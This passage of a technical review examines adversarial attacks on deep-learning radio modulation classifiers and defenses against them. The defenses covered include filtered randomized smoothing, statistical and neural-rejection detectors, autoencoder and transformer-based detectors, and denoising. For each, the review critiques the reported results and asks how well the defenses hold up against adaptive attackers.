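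On two image datasets, Pfrommer and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool ordinary classifiers through directions that contribute nothing to their accuracy. Projection removes those directions. They compare methods by the volume of the certified region, which projection increased by many orders of magnitude. However, volume is a poor measure of robustness against a jammer who can choose a direction, because the certified radius is still R in the directions that remain.

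### Accuracy under attack

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested the combined defense on RML2016.10a with VT-CNN2. It raised accuracy by an average of 19.37 percent under FGSM and 18.21 percent under PGD, apparently meaning percentage points. Adversarial training and training on noisy signals both worked against the weakest attack, with an l2 norm of 0.005, but not against stronger ones, where filtering with noise still helped. According to the paper's abstract, the defense was also more accurate than adversarial training and plain smoothing on unattacked signals.

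Most of the gain seems to come from the filter rather than the noise, since training on filtered signals alone raised accuracy under the two attacks by about 20 percent on average.

A filter with a cut-off of 20 helps a lot even though it barely changes the SPR, and an experiment in *Dual-Domain Constraints* suggests why. It used signals at an SNR of 18 dB in 26 modulation schemes, with perturbations at an SPR of 20 dB. Without a filter, PGD changed the classifier's prediction for 97.65 percent of signals. A filter just wide enough for the signal cut this to 44.62 percent, though it improved the SPR by only 1.38 dB. The success rates of FGSM and the C&W attack fell by about as much. These attacks had been calculated for a receiver without a filter, and removing a quarter of a finely tuned perturbation's power apparently removes much of its effect.

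The gains in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* may have the same cause. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues don't state whether the attacker's gradient passed through the filter, and if it didn't, the attack was not adaptive.

### The certified radii

For certification, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used 10,000 votes, an error probability α of 0.001 and σ = 0.001, which they found to give the best balance of accuracy and robustness. They give 0.01 and 0.02 as examples of the radii at which they measure certified accuracy. These radii are inconsistent with the other settings, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 supports a radius of at most 3.20σ, or 0.0032. Changing the filter's position or the signals' scale can't raise this limit as long as the filter's largest gain is 1.

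Zhang, Zhong and colleagues define the noise as having variance σ² but later call 0.001 itself the variance. The value is more plausibly the standard deviation, which puts the noise 15 dB below the signal. The radii of 0.01 and 0.02 are then either a general illustration or an error. A variance of 0.001 could explain these radii, because the standard deviation would be 0.032 and the largest possible radius about 0.1. But RML2016.10a signals have an l2 norm of roughly 0.09 to 0.1, so the noise would have about 30 times their power, or 10 times after filtering, and VT-CNN2 could hardly recognize anything.

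On that reading, the certificate covers perturbations down to an SPR of about 29 dB at best. The weakest attack in the accuracy tests had a norm of 0.005, more than 1.5 times the largest possible certified radius, so the certificate doesn't guarantee any of the reported gains under FGSM and PGD.

The certified accuracy curves compare ordinary training, adversarial training, plain smoothing, and smoothing with the filter after the noise. The filter-first version has no curve. All four methods use the same σ, so their ranking is meaningful even if the axis units are wrong. Both kinds of smoothing did better than adversarial training, which is unsurprising because adversarial training did not include noisy signals and the certificate requires a stable prediction under noise.

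The paper contradicts itself on whether the filter improves smoothing, which is the most important comparison for the new method. Its abstract and conclusion state that filtered smoothing outperforms plain smoothing, but its discussion of the curves states that plain smoothing "consistently outperforms other models" while the filtered version achieves a "relatively high" trade-off. The curves support the weaker claim that smoothing certifies more signals than adversarial training does at the same small radius, but they don't establish that the filter raises the certified power.

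A fairer test would use the filter to allow more noise. Certifying a radius of 0.01, an SPR of about 19 dB, requires a σ of at least 0.0031. At that σ, the noise is about 5 dB below the signal before the filter and 9.5 dB below it afterwards. The classifier might well still recognize BPSK and QPSK, and comparing certified accuracy at that σ with and without the filter would show how much the filter helps. It won't help separate 16-QAM from 64-QAM, which merge at an SPR of 19.2 dB.

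### Homomorphic filtering

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) propose a different, homomorphic filter in *HFAD*, but give no certificate. Homomorphic filtering takes the logarithm of a signal, which turns multiplied components into added ones. It then separates these with an ordinary filter and reverses the logarithm. *HFAD* uses this method to weaken high frequencies, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a basic source of the classifier's vulnerability, and combines it with data augmentation, which uses altered copies of the training signals. They report high accuracy on clean signals and resistance to black-box attacks and a wide range of white-box attacks.

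An earlier version, *Homomorphic Filtering Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, describes the filter as weakening the *low* frequencies. Image engineers use homomorphic filters this way to even out lighting. For an I/Q signal centered on zero frequency, such a filter would remove the signal and keep the out-of-band part of the perturbation. The two descriptions therefore can't both fit the same defense unless "low" refers to something other than the signal's ordinary spectrum.

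Adding a vote would give this defense a certificate if the noise is added before the filter. The usual radius then applies, however irregular the filter is. If the filter comes first, it can greatly magnify tiny differences between signals, because the slope of the logarithm grows without limit near zero. Unless the design adds an offset to avoid this, the filter has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the filter-first theorem gives a radius of zero.

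Little new work has studied filtering as a defense since 2024. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues surveyed defenses that clean up the signal before classification, and HFAD was the only filter among them. They object that such methods change a signal locally without modeling what clean signals look like as a whole.

### An attacker who stays in the band

Getting around a filter is easy for an attacker who knows it. A linear filter doesn't obscure the gradient, which follows directly from the chain rule:

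∇ₓ L(f(Hx)) = Hᵀ ∇L, evaluated at Hx

Multiplying the gradient by Hᵀ weakens its out-of-band part, so an attack calculated through the filter puts most of its power in the filter's passband. If the receiver also adds noise, the attacker averages this gradient over many noise draws.

*Dual-Domain Constraints* uses nearly this method. Its attack applies the filter to the gradient at each PGD step, then keeps the perturbation only at the times when the classifier is most sensitive. The attacker is the transmitter, which knows its own bandwidth and can guess the eavesdropper's filter from it. Without a filter, the attack changed the classifier's answer for 92.84 percent of signals, slightly fewer than PGD. With the filter that had stopped more than half of the PGD perturbations, it changed 90.17 percent. The attacker didn't need to guess the filter exactly, because the rate never fell below 87.9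 percent across four filter types and three bandwidths.

An attack loses little strength by staying in the band, even against a receiver with no filter. *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) builds the perturbation directly from the 31 lowest frequencies of an RML2016.10a window. Only 1.7 percent of its energy fell outside the band, compared with at least 22 percent for FGSM, PGD and a universal perturbation. After 100 steps, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy to 15.86 percent, averaged over all SNRs, while PGD with the same limit on each value cut it to 17.74 percent after 30 steps. The paper doesn't test the attack against HFAD, although three of the same researchers worked on HFAD, which was published that year. The attack transferred poorly, since perturbations calculated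 on other networks left the same classifier with 32 to 37 percent accuracy, but a version that trained on several networks in turn transferred better than PGD.

Image researchers had learned the same lesson some years earlier. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes a black-box attack that consistently got past image-transformation defenses. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that defended classifiers were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones. Pfrommer and colleagues cite a defense that kept only an image's strongest frequency components and that Tramèr and colleagues later broke with an adaptive attack.

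None of this affects the certificate, which covers perturbations of any shape. But against an in-band attacker, the extra allowance for out-of-band interference gives no benefit, so the filter helps only by removing smoothing noise.

The certificate even covers an attack that doesn't look like added interference at all. In *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020), the transmitter hides its modulation by passing its own signal s through a short calculated filter a and sending

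s + ε(a ∗ s)

where ∗ stands for filtering and ε sets the strength. A filter can't create frequencies that its input lacks, so the change lies entirely within the signal's band and a low-pass filter at the receiver can't remove it. But it is still a difference between two signals, with a norm of ε‖a ∗ s‖. If that norm is below R when the signal reaches the eavesdropper, the vote can't change.

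## Can a receiver detect and reject a perturbed signal?

An attacker who keeps the perturbation inside the signal's band can get past a filter. A receiver can also check whether a signal looks perturbed, without altering it. If it does, the receiver can withhold its answer, try another classification method or alert an operator. This works only if perturbed signals differ from clean ones in a way the attacker can't hide, and if the receiver doesn't reject too many clean signals.

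### Statistical tests on batches of signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, proposed two early tests. The defender in their scenario is a jammer that looks for BPSK signals, because many packets begin with a BPSK preamble and corrupting the preamble destroys the packet. The attacker is a transmitter that perturbs its own BPSK signals so that the jammer's classifier labels them QPSK.

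Each test reduces a signal to a single number. One is the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR), the signal's highest instantaneous power divided by its average power, which differs between modulation schemes. A constant channel gain cancels out of this ratio, so Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expect it to survive transmission better than raw amplitudes would. (Echoes don't cancel, because delayed copies can create new peaks.) The other number is the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities,

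H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero if the network is certain of one scheme and largest if it finds all of them equally likely. After training, the network was nearly certain about most clean signals, while its outputs for perturbed signals were spread over a wide range.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares a batch of these numbers with a batch from clean signals. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each batch that lies below that value, and it records the largest difference D between the two shares. The p-value is the probability that two batches from the same source would differ by at least D. For two batches of n signals each, it is roughly

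p ≈ 2 · exp(−nD²)

so the same difference becomes much stronger evidence as the batches grow.

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller used four modulation schemes from RML2018.01A and attacked the classifier with FGSM at ε = 0.1, which is an SPR of about 17 dB if the signals have unit average power. The attack cut accuracy from 99.9 to 48.2 percent. The table gives the p-values for the PAPR test. The "clean" columns are controls that compare two clean batches.

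| Scheme | 50 signals, attacked | 50 signals, clean | 200 signals, attacked | 200 signals, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0044 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.986 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.241 | 0.00006 | 0.854 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.358 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.45 |
| 16-QAM | 0.241 | 0.508 | 0.0144 | 0.543 |

With 50 signals, the test could not flag the attack on 16-QAM, since two clean batches would differ by that much about one time in four. With 200 signals, the p-value fell to 0.0144, low enough to flag the attack at the 5 percent significance level but not at 1 percent. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller explain that 16-QAM needs more than 1,024 samples per signal for a stable PAPR, because its symbols have different amplitudes and a short signal may contain an unusual mix of them.

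In one control, two batches of 50 clean BPSK signals differed with a p-value of 0.0044, so a receiver that raised an alarm at 1 percent would have falsely reported an attack. This was probably chance, as the two tests included 16 controls in total. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expect control p-values to approach 1 as batches grow, and they divide the other p-values by them. But when there is no underlying difference, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the batch size, so this division has no clear meaning.

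The entropy test separated the batches far better. Even for 16-QAM, the p-value was 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ with 50 signals and 1.0 × 10⁻²² with 200.

Both tests detect a shift in a batch and don't identify which signals in it caused the shift. The difference D does show how well the same number would work on one signal at a time, because D is the most by which the detection rate of any single cut-off can exceed its false alarm rate. The p-values for 200 signals imply these differences:

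| Scheme | D for PAPR | D for entropy |
|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.320 | 0.955 |
| QPSK | 0.225 | 0.875 |
| 8PSK | 0.335 | 0.825 |
| 16-QAM | 0.155 | 0.500 |

A PAPR cut-off that falsely flags 10 percent of clean 16-QAM signals would catch at most about 26 percent of the attacked ones. Entropy could detect attacks on individual signals, at least for the three simpler schemes, but the signals tested were strong and the network classified them almost perfectly. Noise also makes a network uncertain, so the entropy of clean and attacked signals would overlap much more when the signals are weak.

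The batch tests also assume that the attacker perturbs every signal in the batch. If the attacker perturbs only a tenth of the signals, D shrinks to a tenth of its value. For 16-QAM, the PAPR test would then need roughly 15,000 signals per batch to reach the 5 percent level, and the entropy test about 1,500.

FGSM takes one step and often leaves the network's output probability spread across several schemes, which the entropy test detects. An attack with more steps can continue until the network assigns high probability to the wrong scheme, which makes the entropy low again. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller did not test such an attack.

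### Neural rejection

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed a detector that judges each signal separately. Their method, neural rejection, replaces the last step of VT-CNN2 with a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that compares its input with selected training examples. It works as follows:

1. Train VT-CNN2 in the usual way.
2. Run 10,000 training signals through it and collect the outputs ξ of its last feature layer.
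3. Train the SVM on these features, with one score for each modulation scheme.
4. For a new signal, pick the scheme with the highest score, but reject the signal if that score is below a threshold Θ.

The score for a scheme is

S(ξ) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ · exp(−γ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖²) + b

where the ξᵢ are stored training examples, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the example belongs to the scheme, and αᵢ, γ and b are constants. The exponential is close to 1 if the new signal's features lie near a stored example and close to 0 if they lie far away. Features unlike anything in training therefore add almost nothing to any score, and the receiver rejects the signal. An ordinary output layer has no such safeguard, because its probabilities always add up to 1 and it can be very confident about strange inputs.

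Zhang and colleagues chose the last feature layer because a perturbation's effect grows through the network. At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between a clean signal and its perturbed version, which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Under FGM, the distance grew from layer to layer, and at the last layers it was much larger than with random noise of the same power.

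They strengthened the network with two changes to its training. Label smoothing replaces the label l, which has a 1 for the correct scheme and 0 for the rest, with

l′ = l − α(l − 1/N)

where N is the number of schemes. With α = 0.1 and 11 schemes, the correct one gets 0.9091 and each of the others 0.0091. The network no longer has a reason to push its scores to extremes, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this overconfidence makes networks sensitive to perturbations. Unlike the likelihood labels of Maroto and colleagues, smoothed labels treat every wrong answer alike, so a 16-QAM signal is as likely to be BPSK as 64-QAM.

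The other change adds Gaussian noise to the training signals. The paper gives its variance as 0.003, which would make the noise far stronger than the signals at RML2016.10a's usual scale. The figure is more plausibly the standard deviation, which would make the noise about 6 dB weaker than the signal.

To measure the benefit, Zhang and colleagues estimated how far each I and Q value must move before the runner-up overtakes the correct scheme:

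ε_L = (S_correct − S_runner-up) / ‖∇S_correct − ∇S_runner-up‖₁

The average rose from 0.00113 to 0.00167 with the two changes, which corresponds to about 3.4 dB more perturbation power. The formula is approximate because it assumes the scores are linear around each signal.

### How well neural rejection works

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to reject 10 percent of the clean signals that the system would otherwise classify correctly. The false rejection rate across all clean signals is likely to be higher, because signals that the system misclassifies probably have lower scores, so the receiver would reject more of them.

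The attacker, who knew both the network and the SVM, used one-step FGM to look for a wrong answer with a score above the threshold. The table shows the percentage of attacked signals that the receiver either classified correctly or rejected, at an SNR of 10 dB. PNRs of −10 and 0 dB correspond to SPRs of 20.4 and 10.4 dB.

| Scheme | No defense, −10 dB | Neural rejection, −10 dB | No defense, 0 dB | Neural rejection, 0 dB |
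|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 64.4 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| QPSK | 1.9 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| 8PSK | 1.2 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| 64-QAM | 12.7 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 34.4 |
| PAM4 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |
| CPFSK | 65.7 | 97.8 | 1.6 | 34.5 |
| GFSK | 74.5 | 89.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 |
| AM-DSB | 61.0 | 85.9 | 21.0 | 61.3 |
| AM-SSB | 16.5 | 98.5 | 0.1 | 59.2 |

(CPFSK and GFSK are forms of frequency-shift keying. The paper leaves out schemes with a clean accuracy of 40 percent or less, which removes 16-QAM and wideband FM.)

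The average over these nine schemes rose from 43 to 74 percent at a PNR of −10 dB, and from 7 to 32 percent at 0 dB. The defense did worst on BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK. At 0 dB, the receiver accepted a wrong label for about 98 percent of the attacked QPSK signals, even though the attack took only one step. At −10 dB, where the SPR was 20.4 dB, 69 percent of them still got past the detector with a wrong label. The distances between constellations can't explain this failure, because turning QPSK into 8PSK takes an SPR of 8.2 dB, so the signals were still clearly QPSK.

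Scoring a detector this way also gives it credit for random rejections. A receiver that rejected a random 10 percent of all signals would "stop" 10 percent of the attacks that fool the classifier. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) tested the system against universal perturbations, which don't depend on the transmitted signal and are therefore easier for a jammer to use. In each of ten trials, they computed one perturbation from 50 training signals, with full knowledge of the system and its threshold, and applied it to 5,490 test signals. At a PNR of 0 dB, neural rejection scored almost 20 points higher than the undefended network. The receiver again rejected 10 percent of correctly classified clean signals, so if rejections counted as successes here too, random rejection could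 have produced up to half of that gain.

### Adversarial retraining with an autoencoder

A detector needs to catch only the perturbations that the classifier can't handle. In *Robust Automatic Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversarial Attacks*, Sahay, Love and Brinton (2021) therefore combine two defenses. They retrain the classifier on FGSM perturbations of several sizes, so that it can classify weakly attacked signals, and add a detector for strong attacks.

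The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode its input and then reconstruct it. (Other defenses use autoencoders to clean the signal.) Because it trains only on clean signals, it should reconstruct them well and make larger errors on anything unfamiliar. The receiver flags a signal x if

‖x − U(x)‖² ≥ T

where U(x) is the reconstruction. Sahay and colleagues set the threshold T from reconstruction errors on training signals with a perturbation of a chosen size.

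The defense was tested on the ten modulation schemes of RML2016.10b at SNRs from 0 to 18 dB, with a convolutional network and a recurrent one. Every signal was scaled to unit energy, so an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.01 has an SPR of 15.9 dB. For weaker perturbations, retraining made the convolutional classifier up to five times as accurate as the original. At ε = 0.01, the autoencoder flagged more than 80 percent of attacked signals, and its detection rate approached 100 percent for stronger attacks. With an l2 limit, the detector took over from the retrained classifier at an SPR of about 20 dB.

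The false rejection rate was much lower than 10 percent if the receiver used every sample. To save computation, Sahay and colleagues also tried keeping only some evenly spaced samples, which led to many more false rejections:

| Samples kept | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.48% | 2.24% |
| 1 in 2 | 5.69% | 5.45% |
| 1 in 4 | 18.85% | 12.54% |
| 1 in 8 | 10.44% | 8.21% |

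All six of the autoencoder's layers are linear, so together they are equivalent to a single linear operation. The reconstruction error therefore measures how much of the signal's energy lies in components that this operation doesn't reproduce. FGSM perturbations have much of their energy outside the signal's band, so they're easy to detect this way. An attacker who keeps the perturbation within the components that the autoencoder reproduces well would barely raise the error.

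In Sahay and colleagues' paper, the attacker knew the classifier but did not account for the autoencoder. The paper cites earlier work showing that such detectors are ineffective for images once the attacker accounts for them.

### The hybrid defense and a fairer test

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing test in their work on a hybrid defense, published in a journal in 2022 and online in 2024. They used the two-stage attack described earlier, which causes a wrong answer and then lowers the alarm score, here the reconstruction error. For a fair comparison with their own detector, they set both thresholds to reject 10 percent of clean signals.

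The autoencoder's accuracy against this attacker was 10 percent. If that means it flagged 10 percent of attacked signals, it did no better than rejecting signals at random, because it also flagged 10 percent of clean ones.

The hybrid defense keeps neural rejection but replaces label smoothing and noise with customized adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same power limit for every signal. If a signal already lies close to a decision boundary, a large perturbation pushes it deep into another class, and the network distorts the boundary to fit both. Customized training instead gives each signal i its own limit εᵢ:

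1. Attack the signal with PGD within its current limit.
2. If the attack succeeds, keep the limit for the next pass through the training set. If it fails, raise the limit, up to a maximum.
3. Soften the label in proportion to the limit: y′ = (1 − cεᵢ)y + cεᵢu, where c is a constant and u is a random label.
4. Update the network on the perturbed signal and its softened label.

The classifier trains on signals near a boundary with a small limit on attack strength and almost certain labels, and on signals far from any boundary with stronger attacks and less certain labels. Zhang and colleagues expected this to push the classes further apart in the last feature layer, leaving more empty space where the SVM can reject signals. A two-dimensional plot of the features did show clearer separation.

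They tested the system on 1,000 RML2016.10a signals at an SNR of 10 dB, with a PGD attack that knew the network and the SVM. At a PNR of −10 dB (an SPR of 20.4 dB), the results were:

| Comparison | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Customized training over label smoothing and noise, both without rejection | 17 points |
| Hybrid defense over neural rejection with label smoothing and noise | 12 points |
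| Hybrid defense over the adversarially retrained classifier | 30 points |

The gains grew with the PNR. On clean signals, the undefended network was 74.5 percent accurate and the customized one 75.5 percent, so this is one of the few forms of adversarial training that didn't lower clean accuracy. A likely reason is that the limits vary from signal to signal, although all the tests were at one fairly high SNR. The paper's 78.7 percent accuracy for the full system may exclude rejected signals.

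The PGD attack was sensibly designed to lower the correct scheme's score while raising that of the best wrong one, but the SVM may have made this harder than it should be. The score and its gradient contain the same exponential, so both nearly vanish when the features are far from every stored example. If an early step moves the signal into such a region, the gradient gives almost no direction back out, and the receiver rejects the signal. This could be an example of the obfuscated gradients described by Athalye and colleagues, and a larger rejection region would make it worse. The attack also stopped as soon as its objective hardly changed between steps, as happens in a flat region. An attack that starts from several points, or one that matches the internal features of a clean signal from another class, would show how much of the gain is real.

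### A transformer with an indicator token

Running an SVM after a neural network takes time and requires training a second model. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) builds the detector into the classifier instead. Its transformer represents each segment of the signal as a vector of 128 numbers. Like other transformers of this type, it adds an extra vector, the classification token, which gathers information from all the segments and is used to produce the final answer. The new design adds a second extra vector, the adversarial indicator token, which gathers information in the same way. After four layers, two small layers use this token to classify the signal as "clean" or "attacked".

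Training combines the two tasks:

loss = β · [L_class(x) + L_class(x + δ)] + (1 − β) · [L_detect(x) + L_detect(x + δ)]

L_class compares the predicted modulation with the correct one for both the clean signal x and the perturbed signal x + δ. L_detect compares the token's decision about whether a signal is perturbed with the true label. With β = 0.1, detection gets nine times the weight of classification. To protect clean accuracy, the network starts from weights trained on clean signals. The PGD perturbations get stronger as the SNR rises.

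Zhang and colleagues attacked the whole network, token included. At each step, the attack moved the signal toward a wrong modulation and toward the "clean" decision. These are the detection rates on 1,000 attacked signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB:

| Attack | PNR of −10 dB | PNR of 0 dB |
|---|---|---|
| FGM (one step) | 85% | 89% |
| PGD (many steps) | 80% | 68% |

More power made the one-step attack slightly easier to detect but made PGD harder to detect. That is plausible for an attacker who knows the detector and can use the extra power to avoid it. Under PGD at a PNR of 0 dB, the receiver flagged 68 percent of signals and accepted a wrong label for 32 percent, so it accepted almost none with the right label.

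The same experiment was also a harder test for neural rejection. Under PGD at 0 dB, it failed to reject and misclassified almost 100 percent of attacked signals, and the adversarially trained transformers did equally badly. The experiment did not include the hybrid defense. The token also did well on a dataset with fading and impulsive noise, missing 13 percent of attacks while the other defenses missed almost all of them.

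The transformer processed 1,000 signals in 0.21 seconds, as fast as the same design without a token, while neural rejection took 2.43 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also report that, under attack, the transformer concentrates its attention on about 38 of the 256 input values, compared with 165 for an adversarially trained transformer. They interpret this as a focus on the features that matter, but it could equally mean that an attacker has fewer values to change.

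The paper doesn't report the false alarm rate separately. Its accuracy figure pools 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked signals, and this equal mix favors a detector that raises the alarm often, because catching more attacks can make up for many false alarms. At a PNR of −10 dB, the pooled accuracy under PGD was 26 points above that of neural rejection and about 10 points above that of the adversarially trained transformers. Unlike the hybrid study, the paper also doesn't hold the false rejection rate constant in its comparison.

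The attack may also be weaker than it could be. It adds the classification and detection losses, so once the classifier is wrong, it can keep increasing the classification loss instead of avoiding the alarm. The attack used to retest the autoencoder avoided this problem by switching goals once the classifier was wrong. The paper's text and pseudocode also give different labels for the detection loss, and the version in the text would push signals toward the alarm and inflate the detection rate. Zhang and colleagues probably ran the correct version, since detection under PGD fell as power increased, but the 68 percent is still best read as an upper limit.

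### When attacks are rare

A false rejection rate of 10 percent sounds tolerable in an experiment where half or all of the signals carry a perturbation. In use, most signals are clean. Suppose a receiver picks up 100,000 signals, of which one in a thousand is under attack, and its detector catches 80 percent of attacks:

| | Signals | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 80 | 20 |
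| Clean | 99,900 | 9,990 | 89,910 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,070 | 89,930 |

Only 80 of the 10,070 rejected signals, or 0.8 percent, were under attack. An operator investigating the alarms would examine about 126 signals for each real attack. A receiver that classifies a million I/Q samples per second in windows of 128 would raise about 780 false alarms every second.

In general, if p is the share of signals under attack, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate, the share of alarms that are real is

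p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

With the two-fold defense's false rejection rate of 2.48 percent, only about 3 percent of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, either 11 percent of signals must be under attack or the false rejection rate must fall to 0.08 percent. A threshold that strict would miss many more attacks. It would also be hard to set, because the 1,000 clean test signals in the transformer experiment would produce only about one false alarm.

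Whether this matters depends on what the receiver does after an alarm. A cognitive radio that stays off the channel loses a tenth of its opportunities to transmit. An eavesdropper that can try again on the next window loses little. A jammer who only wants the receiver to stop classifying signals can trigger the detector instead of evading it.

Combining several windows from the same transmission can reduce detection errors. If the receiver raises an alarm only when it rejects at least five of ten windows, and errors in different windows are independent, the false alarm rate drops from 10 to 0.16 percent and the detection rate rises from 80 to 99 percent. With one transmission in a thousand under attack, 38 percent of alarms would be real. However, errors in neighboring windows are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual channel or a weak transmitter affects all the windows.

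A receiver can also use a detector's alarm without discarding the signal. In *Robust Generative Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Intelligent Modulation Recognition*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues object that rejection loses information. Their system treats the detector's output as a degree of suspicion and uses it to weight two classifier branches, one for clean signals and one for perturbed ones. A false alarm therefore changes the weights, but the receiver still classifies the signal.

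Zhang and colleagues' detector works on the classifier's outputs, which reveal strong perturbations but not very weak ones. To make weak ones easier to detect, the system first splits the signal by empirical mode decomposition. This method draws one smooth curve through the signal's peaks and another through its troughs, then subtracts the average of the two from the signal. Repeating the process isolates the fastest variations, which the system amplifies before running the detector. The design assumes a black-box attacker whose perturbations have more high-frequency power than clean signals. Perturbations confined to the signal's band don't fit that assumption, so amplifying the fastest variations would do little to expose them.

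## Can a denoiser remove the perturbation before classification?

A denoiser estimates what the signal looked like before the attack and passes the estimate to the classifier, so the receiver can try to identify the modulation of a suspicious signal instead of rejecting it. Removing the perturbation is harder than removing ordinary noise, because the attacker chooses it. Denoising can also blur details that the classifier needs, which lowers accuracy on clean signals.

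### Autoencoders and the set of clean signals

The autoencoders used as detectors rebuild their own input. A denoising autoencoder instead receives a corrupted signal and has to rebuild the clean one. If x is the clean signal, n the corruption and U the network, training minimizes the average of

‖U(x + n) − x‖²

The corruption can be random noise or perturbations from an attack. The best possible U returns the average of all clean signals that could have produced the input, weighted by their probability. For a BPSK symbol, which is either +1 or −1, received as r with Gaussian noise of variance σ², this average is

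U(r) = tanh(r/σ²)

When σ = 0.4 and a perturbation moves the symbol from 1 to 0.8, the denoiser still estimates 0.9999, so it removes the perturbation almost completely.

A window of 128 I/Q samples contains 256 numbers, but at eight samples per symbol it covers only about 16 symbols. Those symbols, the pulse shape and a few channel values determine nearly all of a noiseless signal, so clean signals occupy a small subset of the possible inputs, often called a manifold. Denoising moves an input back to a nearby point on the manifold. This removes perturbations that point away from the manifold, but not those that move the signal along it toward another modulation scheme.

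The BPSK formula also assumes that the modulation scheme is known. If the signal might be PAM4, a value of 0.8 could be a noisy version of a different level. A denoiser for many schemes has to infer the constellation from the whole window, so an attacker can try to fool it in the same way as the classifier.

In *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018), an early test outside radio, a denoising autoencoder raised a classifier's average accuracy over a range of attack strengths from 13.76 to 95.55 percent in a "semi-white box" setting. In a black-box setting, accuracy rose from 18.54 to only 78.37 percent. The defense therefore did better against the better-informed attacker, who should be able to do at least as much harm. That attacker probably knew the classifier but not the autoencoder, which had learned to remove that kind of perturbation.

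### Pre-training the classifier's layers

An autoencoder can also help without cleaning the signal at run time. Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, trained an autoencoder to reproduce signals, then copied the weights of its first half, the encoder, into a classifier with the same layers. The encoder reduces 2,048 input values to 256. Because it was trained to keep what is needed to rebuild the signal, it may discard some of the fragile details that an ordinarily trained classifier would rely on. The classifier doesn't use the decoder, so the receiver runs as fast as before.

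The experiments used BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM signals from RML2018.01A and FGSM at ε = 0.1. In the first test, the attacker knew the pre-trained network's weights. The attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 30 percent or more on average, and pre-training significantly reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In a second test, the perturbations came from a separate, conventionally trained network. The pre-trained classifier resisted these too, but the ordinary one was slightly more accurate on clean signals.

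Pre-training also made the attack harder to detect. To detect it, Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the classifier's output probabilities, comparing 50 attacked signals with 50 clean ones. A low p-value indicates an attack.

| Scheme | Ordinary training, attacked | Pre-trained, attacked | Pre-trained, clean control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
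| QPSK | about 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 8PSK | about 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

With the pre-trained network, the attacked 8PSK batch looked more like a clean batch than the control did, probably because perturbations had scattered the ordinary network's outputs, while the pre-trained network's outputs stayed closer together. The test still detected the attack on every scheme when it used the full dataset, but a receiver that needs a quick decision doesn't have that many signals. Combining pre-training with such a detector therefore gives less than the sum of their separate benefits.

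FGSM is a single-step attack, and Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues report similar results for other attacks but give no figures. Pre-training adds no component in front of the classifier, so a standard many-step PGD attack could test it.

### Rebuilding signals with generative networks

Most later work cleans the signal at run time. Several groups used GANs, whose discriminator penalizes outputs that don't look like real signals. A GAN may end up producing only a few kinds of signal, which is a serious problem when the input could have any of ten modulations. *Mixture GAN For Modulation Classification Resiliency Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses several generators to avoid this and reports about 81 percent accuracy under FGSM.

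The generative defense of Zhang and colleagues, whose detector weights a clean and an adversarial branch, adds a second step to the reconstruction. Its generator G, trained on pairs of clean and attacked signals, rebuilds the input x. The difference x − G(x) should contain most of the perturbation, but also some of the signal's ordinary noise. The system replaces this difference with random noise n of the same power:

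x_regenerated = G(x) + n

This destroys the perturbation's calculated direction and keeps the noise level the classifier is designed for. The amount of noise adapts to each signal, whereas Gaussian training noise has a fixed strength.

On RML2016.10b at an SNR of 10 dB, the system kept 99.63 percent accuracy on clean signals, compared with 81.61 percent for adversarial training and 88.71 percent for training on noisy signals. Under an attack about 6.5 dB weaker than the receiver's noise, it was 10.78 and 15.02 percent more accurate than these two defenses, respectively. The test included only signals that the original classifier had labeled correctly, so that classifier would have scored 100 percent without an attack. The system lost little accuracy on clean signals mostly because its detector sends clean-looking signals to the original classifier. All the attacks were black-box attacks calculated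 on other networks, without the generator.

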